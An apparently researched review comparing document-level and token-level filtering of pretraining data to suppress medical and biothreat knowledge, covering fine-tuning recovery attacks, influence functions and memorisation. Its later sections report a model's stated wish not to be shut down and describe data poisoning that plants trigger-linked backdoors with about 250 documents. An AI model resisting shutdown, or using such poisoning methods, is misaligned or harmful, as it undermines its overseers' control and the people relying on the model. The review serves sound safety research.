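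The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing general instructions almost as often as health questions. When trained to output a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model did better on general instructions but still lagged slightly.

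Their explanation is that refusal training requires the model to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy if it has never been trained on medical words. To check this, they tested how well the models' internal activity distinguished neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models. The document-filtered models had apparently learned more medicine from the remaining documents, enough to make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to separate but not enough to answer medical questions well.

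A developer who removes several subjects with a token filter may not be able to train the model to treat them differently, for example to refuse questions about one and answer cautiously about another.

### Adding errors to the labels

All these results depend on the classifier's labels, and labels for biothreat text may be worse than those for medicine. Rathi and Radford simulated worse labels by flipping a random share of them, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless ones as medical. Their best classifier agreed with the autoencoder's labels 89% of the time. If a is this accuracy and r is the share of labels flipped, then:

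error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With no labels flipped, the error rate is 11%, and flipping 10% of them raises it to about 19%. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first few points of added error and then levelled off. Small labelling errors therefore reduce the slowdown most when the filter's labels are accurate to begin with.

A real classifier's mistakes probably do different damage from random ones. Randomly flipped labels leave isolated medical words scattered across the corpus, each surrounded by blanks or masked text. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole subtopic, such as an unusual disease, and leave complete passages about it in the corpus. The experiment does not show which is worse, but a complete passage seems more useful to a model than the same number of scattered words.

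A developer with a poor classifier can also lower its threshold so that it removes more tokens. When Rathi and Radford did this with loss masking, larger models came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. They reason that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some harmless text of every kind, from which a large model can still learn other subjects. The aggressive filters still made the models worse at everything for a given amount of compute. Using a better classifier remained the better option, since more accurate classifiers generally produced more effective filters when all were set to remove 20% of tokens.

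### A second comparison of documents and tokens

Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medical content from the same educational web pages, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their document filter deleted documents, starting with the most medical, until it had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens. Their token filter used the removal method and hid 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model.

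They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. The table's loss columns show how much higher each model's loss was than an unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. The questions come from MMLU biology and several medical tests, and the loss measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model.

| Parameters | Filter | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
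|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.13 million |
| 113 million | Tokens | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 0.16 million |
| 224 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.12 million |
| 224 million | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 0.18 million |
| 521 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.12 million |
| 521 million | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.18 million |
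| 1.03 billion | Documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |

Token filtering suppressed medicine more at every size, but it also did more damage to biology and to general text. Dividing the biology column by the medical column gives between 0.24 and 0.35 for both filters, and the two never differ by more than 0.02 at the same size. Each unit of lost medical ability therefore came with about the same loss in biology under either filter, so the greater damage to biology may not conflict with the finding that token filtering is less damaging.

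Rathi and Radford's claim concerned filters with equal medical loss, and the table has no document filter that matches the token filter on that measure. Such a filter would have to delete much more text. When the document filter deleted 20% of tokens, it already caught 99% of the documents that Glarou and Jaggi's classifier test set labelled as medical, and fewer than half of the documents it caught were medical. To remove more medical text, it would have to delete documents that mention medicine only in passing, along with the harmless text around those mentions. The table doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that a developer who is satisfied with moderate suppression may do better by filtering documents.

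The test on general text probably exaggerates how much token filtering degrades the model. Glarou and Jaggi ran it on web pages that had passed their document filter, and these pages still contain occasional medical sentences. Unlike the token-filtered model, the document-filtered model was trained to predict such sentences, so part of the token-filtered model's extra loss may be the filter's intended effect.

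### How hard it is to restore the knowledge

The fine-tuning figures of 0.10 million and 0.23 million tokens equal only about ten and 24 papers, at PubMed Central's average of about 9,600 tokens per paper. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted far more, 305 million tokens, but the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions about the removed subject, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether their model could predict the words of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

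A model can get better at predicting papers without learning much medicine, because papers share a style, a structure and many stock phrases. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, when the document-filtered model with 521 million parameters reached the target loss on PubMed papers, its loss on medical questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before fine-tuning. The token-filtered model's gap narrowed from 2.64 to 2.34. Fine-tuning on ten or twenty papers was therefore enough for the models to pick up PubMed's style, but not to restore their performance on medical questions.

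Rathi and Radford ran a similar attack and found a larger advantage for token removal. They compared each filtering method with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to unwanted text. For their largest models, the attack took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens against document filtering as against RMU, 3 times as many against loss masking and 13 times as many against token removal. Token removal was therefore nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering, compared with a little over twice as resistant in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models. Differences in model size, training procedure or filter settings could explain the gap. Both studies found that token removal was more resistant than document filtering, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

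### Training against documents or tokens

Deleting text removes a chance to learn from it, but gives the model no signal about what to avoid. Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to test whether the deleted text could be used to provide that signal. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, adjusting the model to increase its loss so that it predicted the text worse. They used only the documents that were most medical, which held 5% of the corpus's tokens, and kept the document filter in place for ordinary training.

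In the largest model, this suppression raised the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone and 9 times as many as with token filtering. It also reduced performance less than token filtering did, both on general text (+0.01 versus +0.06) and on biology questions (+0.59 versus +1.01). The attack still needed only about 220 papers, and by the end of a longer attack the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

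In models with 113 million parameters, the researchers also compared suppression steps on whole documents with steps that counted only tokens a classifier labelled medical, using either all of those tokens or just the highest-scoring ones. Suppressing whole documents gave 3.05 times the resistance of document filtering alone, compared with 2.43 times for all medical tokens and 2.94 times for the highest-scoring ones. To measure side effects, they divided the rise in loss on biology abstracts by the rise on medical papers. This ratio was 1.11 for whole documents, 1.04 for all medical tokens and 1.12 for the highest-scoring ones, so only the version using all medical tokens spared biology slightly compared with suppressing whole documents.

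This experiment does not establish that documents are the better unit for suppression in general, because it used the most medical documents in the corpus. In a sample of similar documents, about 71% of the tokens counted as medical. Selecting tokens could spare only the other 29%, and selection errors may have cancelled the benefit. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that token selection may prove more useful with documents of mixed content. In an extreme case, suppressing a whole paper that is 5% hazardous would train the model against 19 harmless tokens for every hazardous one.

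### Text that stays in the corpus

Hazardous text can get past a document filter when the classifier misses a whole document, or when a document it correctly labels harmless contains a hazardous passage. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier averages over a document's chunks, so a paper with one medical paragraph would probably pass. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studied imperfect labels and, according to Glarou and Jaggi's summary, found that a filtered model's loss on the unwanted subject falls quickly when even a few documents on it get through. That result concerns missed documents, but the same amount of unwanted text spread through harmless documents could plausibly have a similar effect.

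Shilov and colleagues proposed selective gradient masking to deal with such leaks. During training, it confines what the model learns from labelled text to a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. According to Glarou and Jaggi, it can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect. Rathi and Radford write that, with such methods, the model may in principle learn by itself to direct unlabelled text on the subject to the same parameters. A developer would then need fewer complete labels, whether for documents or for tokens.

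These studies provide only indirect evidence about another option, cutting out or rewriting passages. Token removal comes closest, because the labels cover spans such as "insert the catheter" and the blanks mark where the text was. But a filter that cuts whole passages would also remove the harmless words around the medical ones, and it might join the remaining text without a mark. In the hypothetical corpus of a million documents, a filter that deleted 500-token chunks spared nearly as much harmless text as a token filter. Whether it would suppress knowledge as well as a token filter depends on how much the model can learn from the text around the cut.

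O'Brien and colleagues tested rewriting on whole documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce false versions of the biothreat-proxy papers, one set with subtle errors and one with radical changes, and mixed them into the last part of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on proxy questions. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess answers, and that the separately written errors did not teach them a coherent false belief. Rewriting only the hazardous passages of a paper might cause the same problem.

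### From medicine to biothreat text

Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, compared removing documents with removing tokens on medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues filtered weapons-related text only by document. Applying the comparison to biothreat text therefore requires assumptions. A token filter would work better where hazardous passages are in long, mostly harmless papers. But a token classifier would probably make more mistakes with biology than with medicine, and the label-noise test suggests that even a few more mistakes would make filtering considerably worse.

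Both comparisons are also limited to small models, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, which restricted the choice of tests. Rathi and Radford could not use exam questions on their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones did too poorly, and Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability of correct answers for a similar reason. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a handful of examples supplied by a search tool.

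## What studies of learning show a model learns from

Every filter misses some hazardous text, so its effect depends partly on how much a model can learn from what remains. Some experiments measure this by counting or controlling how often a particular fact, phrase or behaviour appears in the training text.

### One error per token

During pretraining, a model's loss on a stretch of text is a sum of separate errors, one for each token. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it in this form:

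loss = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T)

P₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, P₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on up to the last token, T. Suppose a model has read "The nurse will" and gives "insert" a probability of 0.01, then "the" 0.6 and "catheter" 0.05. With natural logarithms, the three errors are 4.6, 0.5 and 3.0. A count of medical tokens gives each word equal weight, but the model learns little from "the" because it already gave that word a high probability. A 300-token paragraph of instructions might contain only a few dozen tokens that a model could not have predicted from the others.

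Training makes a small change to each of the model's parameters, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of that change. The model learns from tokens in the sense that the loss is a sum over tokens, so the gradient is also a sum, with one term for each token and none for the document.

Each term also depends on the tokens around it. Shuffling the 300 tokens of the example paper's methods paragraph into a random order would leave the token count the same, but the result would not teach anyone the method. The meaning is in the passage, and the document matters only for the context it supplies. Text in one training block can affect the errors in another only by changing the model's parameters in an earlier step. The block containing the paragraph would produce the same gradient whether it came from the paper or from a 150,000-token textbook, as long as the 2,000 or so tokens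 around the paragraph were the same.

### Influence within a document

The gradient describes one training step, but a developer wants to know how a piece of text affects the finished model. The direct test is to train the model again without the text, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function is a cheaper estimate. It asks how a particular behaviour would change if one training sequence counted slightly more. Grosse and colleagues' version is:

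influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the sequence)

The behaviour might be the log-probability of one answer to one question. The curvature describes how sharply the model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. A sequence has high influence if learning to predict it would also make that answer more likely.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, they looked for the training text that leads a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". One influential sequence was about Thanksgiving proclamations. Because the gradient is a sum over tokens, they could also divide the sequence's influence among its tokens, and much of it fell just before the word "George", where the model had to predict the name. Rathi and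 Radford cite this kind of variation within a document as a reason to filter tokens.

The method identifies influential phrases more reliably than influential tokens. The update at each token depends on the tokens before it and on the prediction errors at later ones. If a model gathered information at punctuation marks, a comma could look influential when the words before it mattered more. Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of individual tokens' influence hard to interpret.

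Another approach researchers have tried is to ask what would change if a single token were erased. Erasing it as something to predict means ignoring the model's error on it, as loss masking does. Erasing it as something to read means replacing its internal representation with zeros, which is close to the other effect of removing the token. The researchers did not find a fully satisfying way to define this second kind of erasure. A token therefore has at least two effects on learning, and a count of hazardous tokens does not distinguish them.

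A model can also learn different things from two passages that contain the same tokens in a different order. Training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, and the influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed.

These results are estimates from one family of models. Influence functions poorly match the effects of actually retraining a network, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal workings. The researchers also covered only some of the model's parameters and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

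### French in English web pages

An older example suggests that a model can learn from many short fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a quotation at the end of a sentence. According to Rathi and Radford, researchers could still get basic French from the model by putting suitable examples in the prompt.

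Each page was in English, so the count of French documents would have been zero or close to it, even though the pages contained a small number of French tokens.

French may be an unusually easy subject to learn this way, though. Almost any French sentence gives some practice in common words and grammar, so fragments on unrelated topics reinforce one another. Fragments of different laboratory methods would have less in common.

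### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that could have taught a model each of thousands of facts (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). For Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for several corpora and compared the counts with how often models answered questions about the facts correctly.

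BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents were relevant, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If this trend held for a filter that removed relevant documents at random, removing 90% of them would lower accuracy by about ten points, and removing 99.9% would lower it from 55% to 25%. BLOOM dates from 2022, and later models probably need fewer documents to reach the same accuracy, but the logarithmic pattern explains why a filter with high recall can still leave much of the knowledge in place.

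Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, which Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways. Human readers given the relevant background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not harder for people. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting every document relevant to several hundred questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

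Deleting those documents removed about 30% of the corpus. Common names occur together on many pages, and in a sample of 300 documents that the researchers counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 10,000 relevant documents may therefore mean about 3,300 statements of the fact, or more if some documents state it several times. The researchers counted documents because that was practical, and their results do not establish that the document is the unit models learn from.

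The study also cannot separate the effect of a fact's document count from the effect of its share of the corpus. All the questions for a given model concern the same corpus, so a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share. Separating the two requires corpora of different sizes.

How often a sequence appears in the training data only partly predicts whether a model memorises it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that unmemorised sequences tended to be less frequent and that larger models memorised rarer ones, but also that models memorised some rare sequences and failed to memorise some common ones. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that a small model, with 20 million parameters, usually memorised the documents with the rarest words best. The model could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese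 words from a single token. Specialist biology is full of rare terms, so a model might memorise a technical passage after fewer exposures than its subject's frequency suggests, though it might not be able to use what it can recite.

### Planting a fixed number of documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in corpora of different sizes.

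The experiment used models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard recommendation. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through it, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Three runs of each setting made 72 models in all. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity of the model's text when the trigger was present, and a rise of more than 50 means noticeably degraded text.

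The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked on every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted documents | Planted share of tokens | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
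| 2 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0011% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The 250 documents' share of the tokens fell by a factor of about 22 with no visible loss of effect. In a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, the size Reflection AI used for Beam, they would be 0.0000018% of the tokens. Nobody has shown that the pattern extends that far, but if it does, a hazardous share that rounds to zero is weak evidence about whether a model could learn from the content.

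The same pattern appeared in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had seen, even though the planted share varied from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many planted examples the attack needed.

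The experiments do not establish that the document is the right unit, because each planted document contained one hazardous passage and the two counts were therefore equal. Each document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. Putting the same 250 passages into five long books would reduce the document count to five, but the model would probably learn about as much as before, because training software would cut the books into hundreds of blocks and usually spread them over many training steps.

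In one of the smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues packed more planted samples into each batch (the group of blocks the model processes before each update), and the attack needed more samples to succeed. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on the planted material. If so, the model learns more from passages in separate batches than from the same passages in one batch, whichever documents they came from.

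A model also learns more easily from planted text than from most natural text, because every planted sample contains the same simple association and the trigger appears nowhere else. Documents about a real subject vary in detail and quality, and some contradict one another, so a model might learn much less from 250 of them.

### When a larger corpus weakens memorisation

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted passages from books, invented biographies, test questions and other text. They chose at random which items to insert and how many times, from 1 to 256. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

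The 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of inserted text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent the sensitive text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting that text with more data.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from model size. Souly and colleagues mostly gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, while Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size. The larger models in *Hubble* memorised text after fewer copies, so increasing model size could offset the dilution from a larger corpus.

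That cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and on double the recommended amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. The two studies also tested different kinds of learning, which may account for the rest. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model had learned one simple behaviour, and 250 samples took it well past the threshold for success. Wei and colleagues measured how well a model recalled many separate items, some of which it had seen once or four times, so a small weakening would be easier to detect. Ordinary web text also contains many other biographies and book passages, which may interfere with the inserted ones, but it does not contain the trigger.

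A fact about biology is probably more like an inserted biography than a trigger phrase, so its percentage of the corpus may matter somewhat for a model of fixed size. Across models of different sizes, the number of exposures still seems to be the better predictor, since the percentage can fall twentyfold without changing what the model learns. A reader can calculate the percentage from the number of exposures and the size of the corpus, but can't calculate either of those from the percentage alone.

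The timing of exposures also affects how much a model memorises. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the insertions present during only part of training. A model given the insertions only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout. Wei and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2024), among others, on this kind of forgetting.

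Rathi and Radford's result with delayed masking seems to suggest instead that models retain what they learn early, because their filter lost most of its effect when the model saw medical text for the first 40% of training. But medicine was a large part of their corpus, and a model keeps using general medical vocabulary, whereas a particular person's birthday never comes up again. A model may forget a rare fact from early in training and still retain a broad subject.

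### How to count copies

If a corpus contains three copies of the example paper and training passes over the corpus twice, the model is trained on the hazardous paragraph six times. The experiments suggest recording this as one distinct passage with six exposures, because the two numbers predict different things.

Repetition strengthens a model's memory of the exact text. In *Hubble*, an attacker who already knew most of a person's biography could get the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model almost every time after 16 copies. An attacker with only the person's name succeeded much less often. The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. For one set of news-like passages, the loss showed clear signs of memorisation at 4 copies, while a test of whether the model could recite the text showed them only at 16.

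Rewording seems to produce more flexible knowledge. Wei and colleagues trained other models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and these models could still give personal details when asked questions they had not seen. At high repetition, the larger of these models did better than the original model when the attacker knew only the name. Wei and colleagues compare this with what Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) observed in controlled studies of smaller models.

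The same method failed for exam questions. A model trained on reworded versions of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. Wei and colleagues do not establish why. The two results may not conflict, because a biography states its facts directly, while a multiple-choice question mixes the right answer with three wrong ones.

These findings suggest two adjustments to a count of hazardous passages. Exact copies should count for less than the same number of reworded versions if the concern is usable knowledge, and for as much or more if the concern is recitation. If the logarithmic trend in Kandpal and colleagues' data applies, each further copy should also count for less than the one before, because going from ten exposures to twenty would add about as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

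Software that deletes repeated documents keeps a paragraph that appears in a paper, a review article and a textbook, because the three documents differ. A developer would still have to search for matching passages, and to find paraphrases, the search would need to compare meanings as well as words.

### From facts to procedures

Most of these studies test one fact, one phrase or one simple behaviour at a time. A laboratory procedure requires a series of steps, in the right order and with the right quantities. None of the experiments tested whether a model learns a whole procedure, and there are reasons to expect the relationship between exposures and learning to differ for procedures.

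Suppose a model must recall all eight steps of a medical procedure. If it recalls each step independently with a probability of 55%, the accuracy BLOOM reached on facts with about 10,000 relevant documents, it will recall all eight 0.8% of the time. At 90% per step, it will recall all eight 43% of the time. A moderate improvement on single facts can therefore mean a large improvement on procedures, but the documents that raise a model's accuracy on trivia from 25% to 55% may barely improve its ability to give complete instructions.

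The steps are not really independent, since one passage may list them all, and a model that learned the passage well would know the whole series. But *Hubble* suggests that models can learn a passage unevenly. Its models memorised some kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, so a model may retain one fact from a document and miss another.

A model trained on many harmless manuals might also guess a missing step from how such procedures usually go. Procedures would then be easier to learn than the calculation implies, because of text that no hazard count includes.

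Training on examples does not always produce a general skill. The *Hubble* models improved on some test questions after seeing them just once, but apart from small gains in a few cases, they did not improve on unseen questions of the same type. On one language test, they did worse on contaminated questions in an unfamiliar format than on questions they had never seen. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more planted examples.

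### Harmless text that teaches

The strongest reason to doubt counts of hazardous tokens is that a model can learn a subject from text that no one would label as hazardous. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training text that most influenced a model's answer that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the answer but were at most vaguely related to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the answer but had a related theme. They included a scene with a spaceship's computer, a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert and an account of chronic illness. A classifier looking for text about shutting down AI systems would probably have flagged at most one of these three.

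Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they train their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, although they want to remove tokens that improve medical ability. Some text without medical knowledge will improve that ability, and some medical text won't. They reply that the filter worked anyway, so at the sizes they tested, topic must be a reasonable guide to whether text improves medical ability.

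Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, though, much closer to the 810-million-parameter model than to the 52-billion one. If larger models draw more on text with a related theme and less on text with the same words, topic may become a worse guide as models grow. Filtering became more effective as models grew in their experiments, which is some evidence against this, but only over the range they tested.

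Harmless text can also change what other text teaches. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these planted lists, sometimes mixed with clean lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, and asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions.

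| Planted lists | Clean lists | Answers in German when the user is Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0 | At most 4% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 59% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

Neither the number of planted lists nor their share predicts the result. If every list comes with the name Michael, the training data don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing lists, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour the task. Clean lists without the name show that German goes with the name.

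A similar effect appeared with bird names. Models trained on 600 planted examples of obsolete bird names answered general questions in a 19th-century style at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to between 72% and 77%, again only when the user was Michael.

These results matter less for pretraining than they might appear to, because a web corpus already contains large amounts of clean text of every kind, so hazardous passages always have something to contrast with. The planted examples also needed a distinctive trigger, and the experiments tested habits, such as answering in German, rather than technical knowledge. In one run, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did learn to answer in German from 100,000 planted lists alone, so the effect is not universal. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious set of documents by fine-tuning a model on them alone could wrongly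 conclude that they are harmless.

### Knowledge from several sources

A model may also put together knowledge that no single passage contains. Grosse and colleagues found that a few training sequences had much more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many, so typical behaviour did not come from memorising a handful. *Hubble* has a small example of a model inferring something from indirect evidence. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations in which users revealed their personalities without describing them outright. After 64 copies, the larger model picked the right username for a personality from ten candidates up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. It did little better than chance at picking the personality for a username.

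A token count can include scattered fragments if they are recognisably about the subject, as in the French example. But no count of documents, passages or tokens will detect a danger that arises only when harmless fragments are combined. A developer can look for that combined knowledge only by testing the finished model.

Rathi and Radford suggest replacing topic labels with estimates of influence, so that a filter removes whatever teaches the unwanted ability. Compute is a serious obstacle, because finding the influence of every sequence on a single behaviour requires calculating gradients for the whole corpus, which takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the compute per behaviour by handling many behaviours in one pass. They also tried searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential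 text that uses different words.

Influence estimates also need a model that already has at least some of the ability being studied. A developer who wants to avoid creating a model with dangerous knowledge would have to train one first, presumably a smaller one under tight security, and then assume that the large model would learn from the same text. Grosse and colleagues' comparison of the two model sizes makes that assumption doubtful.
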